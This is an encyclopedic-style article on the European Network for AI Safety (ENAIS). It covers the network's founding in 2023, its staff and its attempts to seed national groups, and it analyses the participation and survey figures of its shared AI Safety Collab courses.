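# The European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS)

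## Why the network was founded in 2023

The European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS, pronounced "e-nice") is a small organisation that links people and groups across Europe who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Its founders worried most about existential risks, meaning outcomes such as human extinction. They announced the network in March 2023, when it had a website, a sign-up form and some volunteers, but no money yet for staff. ENAIS is separate from the similarly named International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members are government bodies.

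### Groups, field-building and two forums

An AI safety group is usually a few people at a university or in a city who run an introductory course, invite speakers and hold socials. The organisers are often volunteers, and often students. Before ENAIS existed, *AI safety university groups* argued for starting such groups to get people interested in working on AI safety and to help them gain the skills for it.

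In the introductory course, participants read a set syllabus and discuss it in small groups led by a facilitator. Many AI safety groups borrow the syllabus from BlueDot Impact, a large provider of online courses in the field. Organisers from 13 university groups later gave their opinions in *AI Safety University Organizing*. They tentatively favoured a course of about seven weeks, and voted nine to two for doing the reading during the session, because many participants don't read thoroughly at home. They put the number of university groups at about 70, up from nearly none a few years before. They also named succession as a significant challenge. A contact list of student organisers presumably goes out of date every time a class graduates, which matters for anyone trying to connect such groups.

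Running a group is one kind of field-building, which Gertler's *Building the field of AI safety* defines as developing talent and creating infrastructure for AI safety. His career review, which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published in April 2026, also counts fellowships, career advice, shared offices and grantmaking as field-building. The argument for this work is that one hour spent bringing in a capable person may lead to many hours of research or policy work. Gertler's example is BlueDot, whose seven staff have reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full-time on AI safety. If BlueDot's courses made each of those people about 10% more likely to join the field, he estimates, it is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, and at 1% the same calculation gives about ten careers.

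In 2023 the large AI safety funder now known as Coefficient Giving asked people in the field what had most influenced their career path. Without prompting, 25% put a university group among their top four influences, compared with 20% for 80,000 Hours and 12% for effective altruism conferences, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. The funder was asking about programmes it pays for, and only people who had already entered the field could answer. Some who credited a group might also have ended up in the same job without it.

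Gertler concedes that field-building can also steer people away from better options, or put off the most capable people with a poor first impression. He mentions critics who think the field has done more harm than good so far, for instance by advertising AI's economic potential and so speeding up its development. He thinks bad outcomes are much rarer than good ones, though he admits that people who never get involved are hard to survey.

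New AI safety groups tend to announce themselves on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) and LessWrong, mostly because many of them grew out of the communities that use these sites. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, and many of its members rank AI among the most pressing problems. LessWrong is a discussion site about reasoning that hosted much of the early argument about AI risk. Many university AI safety groups began as offshoots of effective altruism groups, so their likely volunteers, advisers and funders were already reading these sites. The EA Forum has a tag for posts about AI safety groups, and its *Building the field of AI safety* page lists recruitment notices, including a July 2023 call for organisers at the Cambridge AI Safety Hub.

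*Scaling AI Safety in Europe*, written in 2025 by a field-builder planning a coordination project from Zürich, argues that effective altruism's conferences, offices and networks had let AI safety grow quickly, but that nobody can advertise an effective altruism conference to outsiders as an AI safety conference. The organisers of the 13 university groups disagreed about whether to keep their distance from effective altruism. Some feared that the association would put off students curious about AI.

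### A scattered continent

Esben Kran announced the network's founding on the EA Forum on 22 March 2023, in a post that also appeared on LessWrong. In *Announcing the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS)*, Kran (2023) wrote that AI safety work in Europe was decentralised and that its groups had little contact with one another. Researchers and field-builders who had noticed this problem wanted better coordination and information flow.

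Kran gave no figures for the isolation. Eight days later, 67 people began a three-day retreat in Berlin, about half of them students and all but one based in Europe, according to *AI Safety Europe Retreat 2023 Retrospective* (Wache, 2023). Wache contrasted hubs like the San Francisco Bay Area with continental Europe, where the people were "scattered across many locations". She wrote that she had already known many of them personally, but that it hadn't felt like a community until the retreat.

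Four months after the retreat, Wache asked the participants what had come of it, and 36 replied. Twenty-six mentioned useful connections, and seven had started research collaborations with other participants. The keenest participants were probably the most likely to answer, and Wache sorted the free-text replies into categories herself. Still, seven people starting collaborations after one long weekend suggests that people with reasons to work together hadn't been meeting. The retreat also shows that two organisers with a grant could bring such people together without a permanent network. The case for ENAIS therefore depends more on what people need between such events, which is to know who lives where and whom to ask.

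Kran gave three reasons for working at the European level. A European organisation could deal better with local issues like the EU AI Act, it would make collaboration among members smoother, and free travel within the Schengen area would make events easier to organise.

The AI Act looks like the strongest of these reasons. In March 2023 it was still a draft, it would bind every country in the European Union, and a student group in one city had little chance of following it alone. The travel argument is weaker than it sounds, because the United Kingdom is outside Schengen. *Scaling AI Safety in Europe* calls London the only significant hub in Europe and says that travelling and working there has become much harder for other Europeans. So in practice ENAIS was meant mostly for the continent, and Kran's plans for a newsletter refer to "Continental Europe".

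It is debatable whether a European network should come before national organisations. Under the Zürich plan, local groups grow into strong national organisations, which then form the international network once they have reputations and money to support it with. On that view, ENAIS was founded too early, with few organisations beneath it. But the same plan has the international network start groups in countries that have no national organisation. A good part of Europe had none in 2023, and Kran's list of possible projects already included "community incubation", or helping new groups get started.

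### The volunteers and their promises

Kran had done this kind of work before. Apart Research's profile page, *Esben Kran*, lists him as the founder of that non-profit research institute and a board member of both ENAIS and Effective Altruism Denmark. Through 2022 and early 2023 he recruited for research hackathons on the EA Forum, and he posted an invitation to two more the day after announcing ENAIS.

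He presented the network as a joint effort and thanked nine people: Richard Annilo, Tomas Bueno Momčilović, Per Ivar Friborg, Gergő Gáspár, Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, Jesse Hoogland, Georgios Kaklamanos, Walter Laurito and Karl von Wendt. Gáspár later became the network's executive director.

A "coordination board", which Kran called a decentralised group of temporary volunteers, ran the network at first. The board expected to hand the network over to one or more people in permanent positions, who would work out most of its long-term strategy. Readers could register their interest in a board seat or an executive job, but the executive jobs depended on funding that ENAIS did not yet have. Kran warned that getting it might take several months and told applicants not to quit their current jobs yet.

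The announcement lists five things that the network would organise or create:

- a website that gathers Europe's AI safety hubs and field-building resources in one place, with a map on the front page
- a quarterly newsletter for field-builders and researchers
- a professional network and database of the people and organisations in the field
- events, and one-to-one career advice for people moving into AI safety or between roles within it
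- support for people who want to build a similar organisation in another region

A few volunteers could plausibly manage most of that, but Kran's other plans required more. He wanted to help independent researchers find funding and an employer of record, a company that formally employs someone on another party's behalf and handles payroll and tax. This is useful for a researcher who lives on a grant in one country while the funder and collaborators are in others. He also hoped to support coworking spaces and to help policymakers and technical researchers find each other, so that the network's expertise could shape proposals like the AI Act.

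Regranting, which means passing on money from a large funder in smaller grants, appears only as a project that future directors might take up, along with communication with policymakers and outreach to researchers. It was not a promise that ENAIS made in 2023.

### What a member was

People and organisations joined by filling in a form with their interests, location and openness to collaboration. ENAIS added these details to its database, and members could choose to make their entry visible only to other members. Kran expected the database to show which organisations were active across Europe and to help members find collaborators, colleagues or co-founders, ideally in their own city.

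A "member" of ENAIS was therefore a person or group listed in a directory. A group that signed up did not become a chapter, and the board had no say over its courses or its choice of leaders. Kran did invite members to run their own events under the ENAIS name, with help from other members. This made joining easy, but a person could fill in the form once and never hear from another member, so the number of members would be a poor measure of the network's activity.

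On the map, green markers stood for AI safety groups and blue ones for individual researchers or smaller groups. Kran described the map as incomplete and invited readers to add what was missing. The directory also relied on contributions, and ENAIS was still asking field-builders to add themselves to it in late 2024, in *There are now monthly coordination calls*.

An early commenter on the EA Forum congratulated the founders but reported that the form was almost unusable on a phone. The commenter had lost about ten minutes' work and suggested saving answers automatically or splitting the form into stages. Though minor, the problem mattered because the form was the only way into the database, which was most of what a new member got.

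Otherwise the reception was warm. Readers' votes on the forum have given the announcement 124 points, the highest score in Kran's list of posts there. It drew only three comments.

Kran set the launch event for Wednesday 5 April 2023, three days after the Berlin retreat ended. He first announced it for 19:00, then moved it to 20:00 Central European Time to avoid a clash with another event. The one-hour event was to include a brief overview of ENAIS and how to get involved, short talks from communities around Europe about what was going on in their countries, and time to socialise.

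### A Latin American counterpart

Kran closed by encouraging other regions to set up similar organisations, and offered guidance to anyone who tried. One region is known to have followed the example. In June 2025, Fernando Avalos and ten co-authors announced a Latin American network in *LANAIS (Latin American Network for AI Safety) kick-off*, and they launched it with a video call on 28 June. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) hosted the registration page, *LANAIS Launch Event*, which cites the European network as the inspiration and lists 64 attendees.

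The case Avalos and his co-authors make for LANAIS closely resembles Kran's for ENAIS. They also complain that efforts in their region are isolated, and add that they are underfunded and cut off from the global conversation. They argue that a regional body can handle regional politics better and draw on shared languages and history, whereas Kran had pointed to the AI Act and open borders. Their plans include a public map, a database, occasional events and a directory in which members choose how visible to be. They also want to strengthen the Global South's voice in international discussions of AI, an aim with no European equivalent. LANAIS lists nine board members from Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Ecuador, and two further members from Mexico.

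The new network had less to connect than ENAIS did. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a 2026 survey of the region, describes a thin field now centred on Buenos Aires, where the region's two best-known training programmes have wound down. Eitan Sprejer, who co-founded BAISH, is also the Argentine member of the LANAIS board. BAISH credits the Europeans with the idea, but it is unclear whether ENAIS also gave the hands-on support that Kran had offered in 2023.

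## Staff, services and new national groups, 2024 to 2026

By 2024 ENAIS had two co-directors and a small board in place of Kran's temporary volunteers. Gergő Gáspár, one of the co-directors, introduced them on the EA Forum when he asked for help starting a group in Brussels. He had founded the effective altruism and AI safety groups in Hungary. The other co-director, Manuel Allgaier, was a former director of Effective Altruism Germany. Teun van der Weij, a scholar at the research training programme MATS, was also on the staff. The board consisted of Kran, Dušan D. Nešić and Jonathan Claybrough. Nešić had founded an AI safety group in Serbia and ran operations at PIBBSS, a research organisation. Claybrough sat on the board of EffiSciences, a student-founded French organisation.

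The Brussels call dates from 2024, probably from the second half. A commenter on it mentioned the EU's "new AI Office", which opened that year, and had already done an eight-week policy fellowship "earlier this year". Gáspár didn't say how many hours the ENAIS staff worked or who paid them. Three of the six people he listed had founded or led national groups, which may be why ENAIS put so much effort into helping local organisers.

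### Calls, a newsletter and a directory

In late 2024 ENAIS began a monthly video call for people who run AI safety groups in Europe, usually held on the last Tuesday of the month from 17:45 to 18:10. ENAIS posted the Zoom link and a calendar to subscribe to publicly, so organisers needed no invitation. It is unclear how many people usually joined. If ten groups attended, each would have had two and a half minutes, enough to announce a course or find out whom to email afterwards but hardly enough to work through a problem.

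Gáspár also started a newsletter for field-builders. It came out about once a month, though Kran had promised a quarterly one. The issue of 17 February 2025, *AIS Berlin, events, opportunities and the flipped gameboard* (Gáspár and ENAIS, 2025), listed ten conferences and retreats, most with application deadlines, so that organisers could pass the dates on to their members. It also listed fellowships, job openings, some reading and the details of the next call. It included a message from the founders of AI Safety Berlin, who had just launched their group without funding and were looking for co-organisers.

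Seven of the ten events were effective altruism events, and only two were mainly about AI: a United Nations summit in Geneva and a summer school near London on cooperative AI. Gáspár reminded organisers that people who care about AI safety but not effective altruism often assume these conferences aren't for them. He had met several who didn't know they were welcome. *Scaling AI Safety in Europe*, by a Zürich field-builder, made the same complaint about relying on effective altruism conferences, but in early 2025 a European newsletter could list few alternatives. Soon afterwards ENAIS published the listings in a separate forum post covering the retreats and conferences between March and July 2025.

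In the April issue, *Funding and job opportunities, events, and thoughts on professionals (Fieldbuilders newsletter #8)*, Gáspár (2025) began numbering issues instead of naming them by month, because he often didn't finish before the month was over. If he had kept to roughly one issue a month, the first came out around September 2024. He gave the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2 May deadline and reported that regranters on the funding site Manifund had $2.25 million to give away that year. He also warned people whom the Long-Term Future Fund had turned down that they had to apply separately to its sister fund for effective altruism infrastructure, even if they had ticked the box allowing the first fund to forward their application.

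In both issues, ENAIS asked readers to join its directory and add their group to the map, and supplied an email that organisers could send to their members. Gáspár referred readers to the maps on AISafety.com for an overview of the field's organisations. Kran had wanted ENAIS to be "the go-to access point" for AI safety in Europe, but by 2025 its newsletter was partly a guide to lists made by others, which is still useful to volunteers who have no time to search for them. Organisers could also write to Gáspár for career advice or tips on running a group.

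### How ENAIS seeded a group

ENAIS also tried to start national groups in countries that had no groups or only local ones. This meant finding founders, advisers and money for each new group.

ENAIS began with a public call for expressions of interest. People could use the Brussels form, which took about two minutes, to offer to be a founder, policy or technical lead, volunteer, adviser or funder. ENAIS then published a job description for an executive director working 20 to 40 hours a week. It had no money for the salary yet, so it asked for expressions of interest and let readers suggest other people anonymously. Meanwhile, it looked for local people to back the plan and talked to funders about seeding city and national groups "across the world". If a promising candidate came forward, ENAIS would hold an open hiring round or help that person apply for a grant.

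In a hiring round, a prospective founder competes for a job that someone has agreed to pay for, whereas a founder who applies for a personal grant risks getting nothing, and ENAIS contributes advice and introductions. *Scaling AI Safety in Europe* attributes part of the success of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports local effective altruism groups, to its ability to hand out money. It also mentions that the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, gives student groups about $1,000 each a year in seed funding. ENAIS offered founders no comparable starting grant.

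By February 2025 Gáspár had extended the offer to founders anywhere. In *Start an AIS safety field-building organization at the city or national level*, he reserved most of the hands-on support for people who would consider doing the work professionally, for at least 20 hours a week. Experienced professionals could get it even if they had less time, because he expected them to attract others with similar experience. Any other city or national organiser could book an advising call. He referred university groups to Kairos, which specialises in them.

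### The case for Brussels, and the risk

Brussels had several think tanks working on AI policy, but no AI safety group with paid staff and, as far as Gáspár knew, no university groups. He thought the AI safety community and the EU's AI Office were both short of senior people. He named six organisations that tried to interest professionals in AI safety, and claimed this work would remain neglected even if they and the few others doing some of it doubled their capacity. Staff at the think tanks were too busy to teach newcomers. A paid organiser could draw on their network, run courses, and introduce hundreds of professionals a year to the subject.

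Hundreds a year looks optimistic. Gáspár had been building communities for more than four years, and his introductory courses had reached a little over 300 people. The reader with the policy fellowship offered some evidence of demand, reporting that it took 12 of about 300 applicants, but it is unclear how many of the rest were the senior professionals Gáspár wanted.

He was less sure about events. An organiser in Washington had told him that invitation-only dinners for people in AI policy were valuable, but he was still asking his contacts in Brussels whether they wanted more opportunities to meet.

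Gáspár warned that any new field-building organisation can do harm, and that the risks were "significantly higher" in Brussels because of the city's importance for AI policy. He didn't say what might go wrong, but a group in Brussels, unlike a student group in a smaller city, has officials in its audience. A badly run course or clumsy event could presumably put them off AI safety, or embarrass the think tanks they already listened to.

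Gáspár offered several safeguards. ENAIS was seeking advice from experienced community builders and local policy professionals, and invited outsiders to look for ways the strategy could fail. He particularly wanted to hear from people who thought the new group would do more harm than good, and they could write to him anonymously. The group would also leave meetings with people at the European Parliament to the think tanks. These precautions were sensible, but they all depended on ENAIS's own judgement. Gáspár didn't say what objection would be serious enough to stop the project, and he left the exact strategy to a future founding team.

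### Three job descriptions

ENAIS wrote very similar job descriptions for Brussels, France and the Netherlands. The Dutch one appeared last, probably in the spring of 2025.

| | Brussels | France | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred base | Brussels | Paris | The Randstad, the urban belt that includes Amsterdam and Rotterdam |
| Gross salary | €80,000–120,000 | €55,000–80,000 | €45,000–78,000 |
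| Paid leave | 30 days | 30 days | 25 days |
| Emphasis | AI governance, mid-career professionals | Governance and technical research | Governance and technical research, support for existing groups |
| Local backers | Two organisers living in Belgium | Unnamed community builders in Paris | Six co-signers besides Gáspár |

ENAIS estimated that the Brussels and Paris directors would each keep about €42,000 to €62,000 after tax. It seems to have aimed for the same take-home pay in both cities and set the Brussels salary higher to cover Belgian taxes.

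The two posts differed more in local support than in salary. In Brussels, ENAIS had the help of Tom Dugnoille, a software engineer who organised the city's effective altruism group, and Armand Bosquillon de Jenlis, an independent AI policy researcher. In the Netherlands, it listed nine cities with local groups for the new director to support. The Dutch co-signers included James Herbert, co-director of Effective Altruism Netherlands, Joshua Landes of BlueDot Impact, and the founders of groups in Eindhoven, Tilburg and Rotterdam. Only the Dutch description included measures of success, which were the number of people who entered research fellowships, founded projects or moved into AI safety careers, along with new connections and policy fellows.

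### What became of the groups

By October 2025, ENAIS had helped seed city and national groups, including AI Safety Dublin and the Dutch Network for AI Safety, according to *ENAIS is looking for an Executive Director (apply by 20th October)* (Gáspár and ENAIS, 2025).

The Dublin group's website partly supports this. AI Safety Dublin lists Gáspár as a team member and co-director of ENAIS. The other members are the founder of an AI consultancy, a data scientist and a researcher with a recent PhD, so they seem to run the group alongside other work. According to AI Safety Dublin's *Community*, the group ran courses on AI alignment in March and August 2024 and one on AI policy in July, and has more than 200 people in its community. The first course probably came before the Brussels call. Gáspár clearly helped in Dublin, but the group seems to have started without a job description or a search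 for a paid founder.

The Dutch Network for AI Safety launched in Amsterdam in or around September 2025. The invitation, BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Meet-up Amsterdam*, lists BlueDot, the new network and Effective Altruism Netherlands as hosts, with 37 people signed up. It does not mention ENAIS, but ENAIS probably had a part in the launch. Its head of operations, Dennis Howell, co-founded the Dutch network, and people from BlueDot and Effective Altruism Netherlands had co-signed ENAIS's job description for a paid director of the network. It is unclear whether the network ever got one.

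Before the Dutch Network for AI Safety existed, student groups from five Dutch universities had already met with ENAIS, the Existential Risk Observatory and the campaign group PauseAI, each sending one or two representatives, according to *Dutch AI Safety Coordination Forum*. *Scaling AI Safety in Europe* describes a country with several local groups and no national organisation as a promising place to start, because the groups can form a prototype of one just by coordinating with one another. By 2026 the Netherlands had a second national organisation, Safe AI Netherlands, which grew out of a group in Groningen and has chapters in Utrecht and Amsterdam. Its director, Alexander Müller, lists the Dutch Network for AI Safety as a collaborator, though it isn't clear how the two organisations divide the work.

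In Brussels, ENAIS had wanted the new director to launch the first programmes in early 2025, but there is no sign that anyone took the job or that an organisation called AI Safety Brussels started operating. BlueDot Impact began holding meetups in the city instead, so some of the community events that Gáspár had wanted a local organisation to run did take place. Around August 2025, BlueDot Impact invited people to its "first community gathering" there, *AI Safety Meet-Up Brussels*, and 25 signed up. A later evening on whether the EU can shape AI safety worldwide, *Brussels AI Safety Meetup*, drew 62.

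No group is known to have come out of the job description in France either. France already had CeSIA, an AI safety centre that branched out of EffiSciences and that *Scaling AI Safety in Europe* calls arguably a very strong national organisation. ENAIS had a direct link to the French field through Claybrough, an ENAIS board member who also sat on the EffiSciences board and did contract research for CeSIA. ENAIS may have concluded that a second organisation was unnecessary, or it may not have found a founder or the money.

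When Gáspár made his general offer to founders, one commenter called a local field-building group perhaps the safest kind of AI safety organisation to start, because the model was already proven. The three national job descriptions were a small test of that idea, and they led to one known launch, in the country that already had the most groups. This suggests that even with a proven model, a new group still needs a founder and funding for a salary.

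### A search for a new director

Gáspár was the only director to sign the Dutch job description, and ENAIS no longer listed Allgaier among its staff in October 2025. It is unclear when Allgaier left. By that October, Gáspár was also leaving, to become executive director of Effective Altruism UK. He joined the ENAIS board and was to help choose and train his successor. Van der Weij had also moved from the staff to the board, and was working at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Kran, Nešić and Claybrough were still board members.

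The remaining team was small, and several members also had other roles. Gáspár and ENAIS listed Howell as head of operations and Kambar Orazbekov as policy lead, a post he also held at AI Safety Hungary. Lili Csabai handled operations for AI Safety Collab, the network's shared introductory course, and was head of operations for the Hungarian groups. Evander Hammer volunteered on the course.

ENAIS offered the new director a six-month contract for 20 to 25 hours of work a week at €25 to €40 an hour, depending on experience and location. That comes to between €13,000 and €26,000 over 26 weeks. Renewal would depend on performance and the organisation's funding. The hourly rate is roughly in line with the salary ENAIS had proposed for a full-time Dutch director, but someone with a secure job would have had to give it up for half a year of part-time pay. The job also included raising money for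 new projects.

The director would report to the board on a monthly call. The board had to approve major new programmes and significant expenses, though the advertisement set no threshold for the expenses. Within those limits the director could set the strategy, including whether to keep seeding groups, which ENAIS had pursued in three countries within the previous year.

Who has paid for ENAIS is also unclear. Gáspár and ENAIS named no funder when they advertised the post, and no public record of a grant to the network has been found. Its budget appears to have been tight. The contract was short, and in early 2026 ENAIS told local organisers that it could not pay discussion leaders on its winter course "due to funding constraints". The Zürich field-builder praised ENAIS's work but pictured a European network as "something much bigger". *Scaling AI Safety in Europe* says ENAIS had not become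 that probably because it had too little money and because national organisations were not yet strong enough.

### ENAIS in 2026

ENAIS hoped to have a new director by early December 2025. By about April 2026 it had not announced an appointment on the EA Forum, where it usually posted its news, and it is unclear whether anyone got the job. Its most recent post there invited local groups to join the winter 2026 round of AI Safety Collab. Csabai and Howell posted it together with ENAIS, so the operations team was evidently still at work. The network had posted nothing there about new national groups since the Dutch job description a year earlier.

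Meanwhile, other organisers held the kind of AI safety conference that had been missing from Gáspár's listings. The first Zurich AI Safety Day, in 2025, drew more than 200 participants and over 20 organisations, including the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Its organisers planned a second event at ETH Zurich on 7 and 8 November 2026, with more than 300 participants. In Germany, Jessica, the organiser of the 2026 European Frontier AI Safety Day, expected about 230 people for talks and workshops on policy, and a panel on setting up European AI security institutes. In a Manifund funding appeal, Jessica named the Foresight Institute as co-host and BlueDot Impact and the Global Technology Risk Foundation as supporters. Neither event's organisers mentioned ENAIS as a host or partner, although Kran had cited easier travel to events as one reason for founding a European network.

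## The shared courses, 2023 to 2026

ENAIS's largest project was AI Safety Collab (AIS Collab), which Gáspár and ENAIS called the network's flagship. In AIS Collab, many local groups run the same introductory course at the same time, and a central team does most of the administration.

### Who does what

Anyone who runs an introductory course alone has to collect and read applications, find times that suit everyone, recruit facilitators, and replace those who fall ill. In AIS Collab, the central team handles applications and scheduling, trains the facilitators, supplies advertising templates, and runs a shared Slack workspace.

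The local organiser's main job is to recruit participants. For the spring 2025 round, AI Safety Collab asked organisers to fill in a three-minute form and join a call with the other organisers. They then copied the application template, advertised the course in their area and stayed reachable on Slack. After the course, they met the most engaged participants one to one. Those meetings probably turn participants into members of the local group, since someone who has spent eight weeks in an online group may barely know the local one that recruited them.

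Ideally, a group would bring enough facilitators for its own members, but groups without enough could draw on a common pool. By the summer round, AI Safety Collab had marked bringing facilitators as optional. Groups could also get free help from Amplify, a digital marketing service, though they usually had to pay for their own advertisements.

*AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter* (ENAIS, Csabai and Howell, 2025) estimated that, for the round that began in January 2026, organisers would spend two to ten hours a week on recruitment until mid-January. After that, they would spend at most three hours a week, and possibly none if they didn't lead a discussion group.

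### From twelve weeks to five

In January 2025, Hammer, Gáspár and ENAIS asked groups what they wanted from the next round (*AI Safety Collab 2025*). The draft plan had eight weeks of discussion in groups of five to ten, then an optional four-week project competition. ENAIS kept that format for the spring round, which started on 31 March, and for the summer round, which ran from 4 August to 27 October.

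Participants chose between a policy track, which used BlueDot's materials, and a technical track, which used the AI Safety Atlas, a textbook of more than 600 pages from the French centre CeSIA. The Atlas reported on its funding page that students rated the newer chapters 4.2 out of 5 on average and the older ones 3.7.

The winter course, from 26 January to 1 March 2026, was much shorter. It had an orientation week and four weeks of discussion, all using an Atlas syllabus. The announcement mentioned no project phase or policy track, and ENAIS gave no reason for shortening the course. A five-week course is easier to finish than an eight-week one, so a higher completion rate in 2026 would not by itself mean the course had improved.

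Facilitators were unpaid that winter for lack of funds. This may not have been a change, because the January 2025 plan had also called for volunteers. BlueDot does pay facilitators, and in *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)*, Landes (2026) offered its normal rate to people who lead an official BlueDot cohort in their own city.

### How many people finish

The most detailed figures come from AIS Collab Germany, which ran rounds in winter 2023 and summer 2024. It later added some numbers for spring 2025, when the course was no longer limited to Germany. Its report is still marked as in progress, and the spring section is missing attendance and completion figures.

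| | Winter 2023 | Summer 2024 | Spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 118 | 83 | 372 |
| Accepted | Over 95% | 82 | 312 |
| Took part | 63 attended at least once | 60 attended at least once | 236 placed in groups |
| Finished | 30 | 38 | No figure |
| Projects submitted | Fewer than 5 | 2 | No figure |

In January 2025 Hammer and colleagues advertised a completion rate of 63% "in recent cohorts", and ENAIS repeated the figure for both of that year's rounds without explaining how it was calculated. It probably comes from summer 2024, when 63% of the people who attended at least once finished (38 of 60).

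If so, it is the most favourable figure available. The same 38 people are 46% of the 82 whom the organisers accepted. In the winter round, 48% of those who attended finished (30 of 63), as did about a quarter of those who applied. Across both rounds, 68 of the 123 people who attended finished, or 55%.

Both ways of calculating the rate are reasonable. An organiser deciding how many facilitators to recruit needs to know how many accepted applicants will never attend, which in winter 2023 was nearly half. Someone judging the quality of the sessions may reasonably leave those people out, since they never saw one. But comparing rates between courses can mislead readers who don't know whether each rate includes them.

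Weekly attendance in the winter round fell from about 90% to about 40% by the eighth week. In the summer round it fell from 78% to 38%, then recovered to 48% at the end. These must be percentages of the people who attended at least once, because 90% of the 118 applicants would be more than ever came. On that reading, about 25 people attended the last winter session and 29 the last summer one, fewer than the organisers counted as finishing. So some people finished without attending the last session, which seems reasonable for a volunteer-run course.

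According to AI Safety Atlas' *AI Safety Courses*, courses that use the textbook commonly require 80% attendance and a final project or equivalent contribution for a certificate. If the German organisers had required a project, only two of the 60 summer attendees would have completed the course.

BlueDot Impact got projects from a much larger share of its participants. In its June 2024 alignment course, 50% of participants produced projects, up from 36% in the previous round and 17% in early 2023, and attendance at the eighth session was 67%. BlueDot had introduced templates for proposals and write-ups, weekly goal-setting and more explicit rules for peer feedback, and it had stopped reshuffling groups before the project phase. It suspected that these changes had helped but wasn't sure. BlueDot also selects its participants more strictly, whereas the German organisers turned away only one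 applicant in summer 2024, so teaching can't explain the whole gap.

AIS Collab Germany drew a similar lesson from its own results and recommended mandatory exercises, mandatory final projects with a small prize, and stricter requirements for certificates. ENAIS kept the project phase optional in the 2025 rounds, and the winter 2026 announcement no longer included it.

### The spring of 2025

AIS Collab Germany describes the spring round as about five times the size of the summer 2024 cohort, which slightly overstates the growth. Applications rose four and a half times, and the number of participants about fourfold. AIS Collab Germany also reports that the share of accepted people who became active rose from 73% to 76%. But the 73% counts people who came to at least one session, while the 76% counts people the organisers had assigned to a group, some of whom presumably never came, so the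 real share may well have fallen.

AI Safety Atlas' *Impact* credits AIS Collab with more than 300 students in the second quarter of 2025. A similar ambiguity explains this figure, which is closer to the 312 people accepted than to the 236 placed in groups.

At least 39 of the 234 participants were outside Europe, according to AIS Collab Germany's breakdown by location. That is a sixth of the cohort and about a third of the 122 people whose city is known. They included nine in Bengaluru, eight in New York, seven in Los Angeles and six in Toronto. London had the most participants with 32, followed by Paris with 15 and Berlin with 12. The cohort came from more than 30 countries, according to AI Safety Atlas.

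The organisers did little advertising and relied mostly on established local groups. AI Safety Atlas lists Safe AI London, AI Safety Hungary, Effective Altruism Norway and Paperclip Minimizers among the groups that took part in AIS Collab. Paperclip Minimizers is a Russian-speaking group, which may be why ten participants were in Moscow. Because the online course was not confined to Europe, the participant numbers are a poor guide to how much AI safety activity ENAIS has added there.

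### What the surveys can bear

For field-building, the most important claim about the course is that it brings in people who would not otherwise have engaged with AI safety. Without such people, a course mostly teaches those who would have learned the material elsewhere. AIS Collab Germany estimates that these counterfactual participants made up about 50% of the total in winter 2023 and 25% in summer 2024.

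The apparent fall from 50% to 25% could easily be chance. Eighteen people answered the winter survey and eight answered the summer one, so the percentages represent about nine people and two people. Even if the respondents had been random samples of their groups, the results would be consistent with a true share of roughly 26% to 74% in winter and about 3% to 65% in summer.

The people who answered were probably not typical either. Someone who quit in the third week has little reason to fill in an end-of-course survey, and people who liked the course may tend to credit it. The organisers call the results indicative rather than definitive. The same caution applies to their finding that about 25% of participants planned to explore a career in AI safety, which in the summer round again means two people. They recommended a follow-up survey after three months, which would have shown whether anybody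 acted on those plans, but no results from one are known.

The satisfaction scores are harder to trace. ENAIS advertised an average of 8.9 out of 10 through 2025, then 9.5 for winter 2026, alongside a lower completion rate of 54%. When the German organisers asked participants how likely they were to recommend the course to a peer, the averages were about 7.8 in winter and 7 in summer. Recommending a course isn't quite the same as being satisfied with it, and ENAIS may have used other surveys. But the German winter participants did give the feeling of community an average of 8.9, and if the advertised figure came from there, it measured how much people liked their group.

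Community was the best-rated part of both rounds, at 9.1 in summer, while the reading material got about 4 out of 5. Students can read the Atlas alone for free, so company is a large part of what a local group offers.

### Thousands of participants

In October 2025, Gáspár and ENAIS told candidates for the director's job that AIS Collab had "already reached thousands of participants". The three rounds with published figures had 359 participants in total, counting everyone placed in a group in spring 2025. The summer 2025 round and any undocumented rounds would have needed more than 1,600 participants to bring the total to even 2,000.

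AIS Collab's later count is lower. The page for its Better Futures Fellowship, launched in 2026, lists 2,361 applicants, more than 1,000 participants and 173 trained facilitators across 11 rounds of various courses, so "thousands" looks like a count of applicants. More than 1,000 participants is still a lot for a network with a handful of part-time staff, and the ratio of about six participants per facilitator is plausible for groups of that size. The page also gives an average recommendation score of 8.97 out of 10. If the German rounds are among the 11, the others must have scored much higher.

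### Does a central team save work?

Gáspár (2025) made the general case for AIS Collab in *Your group needs all the help it can get (FBB #1)* on 7 January. He told organisers that they were running something closer to a small educational charity than a club, on top of their studies or jobs. He thought the introductory course took up most of a university group's time during term. If an experienced team did the administration, organisers could learn more about AI safety or run ambitious projects, such as residential bootcamps, that nobody can manage remotely.

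He also thought it could partly solve the problem of succession. When a group's leader moves away, some members may want the group to survive but be unable to spare ten hours a week. They could still lead one or two discussion groups in a shared course.

Gáspár expected several objections. One was that organisers would lose useful experience, and he replied that many of them want to be researchers and have little interest in operations. He said the centre could run several joint courses in parallel to accommodate universities whose terms start at different times. He agreed that meeting in person is better and said groups were welcome to do so, though in his experience it gets complicated with six or more discussion groups at once.

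Adam Jones of BlueDot replied the next day that BlueDot had tried supporting a few groups this way and found that a third party can add more work than it saves, especially on small courses. Gáspár called this the main crux and asked for details.

Jones's explanation was that groups always want something custom: their own facilitators, a room on campus, different readings, a translation. If they were happy with a standard course, he argued, their members could take BlueDot's. Each custom arrangement needs someone to manage it. When a facilitator falls ill or a room becomes unavailable, the local organiser has to deal with the central team as well as the participants. BlueDot's software added to the problem because its parts depended on one another, so a group couldn't easily take just one. Jones thought most of the customising was unnecessary, but groups treated it as essential. If he tried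 again, he would build simple tools that organisers could use without help and avoid taking over the "more 'human' operations".

Gáspár doubted that groups were so inflexible. AIS Collab had already run fairly uniform courses for several groups, and he expected most organisers to compromise in return for the help, especially if they couldn't run a course without it. He thought groups with strong views should run their own. He remained unsure about in-person sessions.

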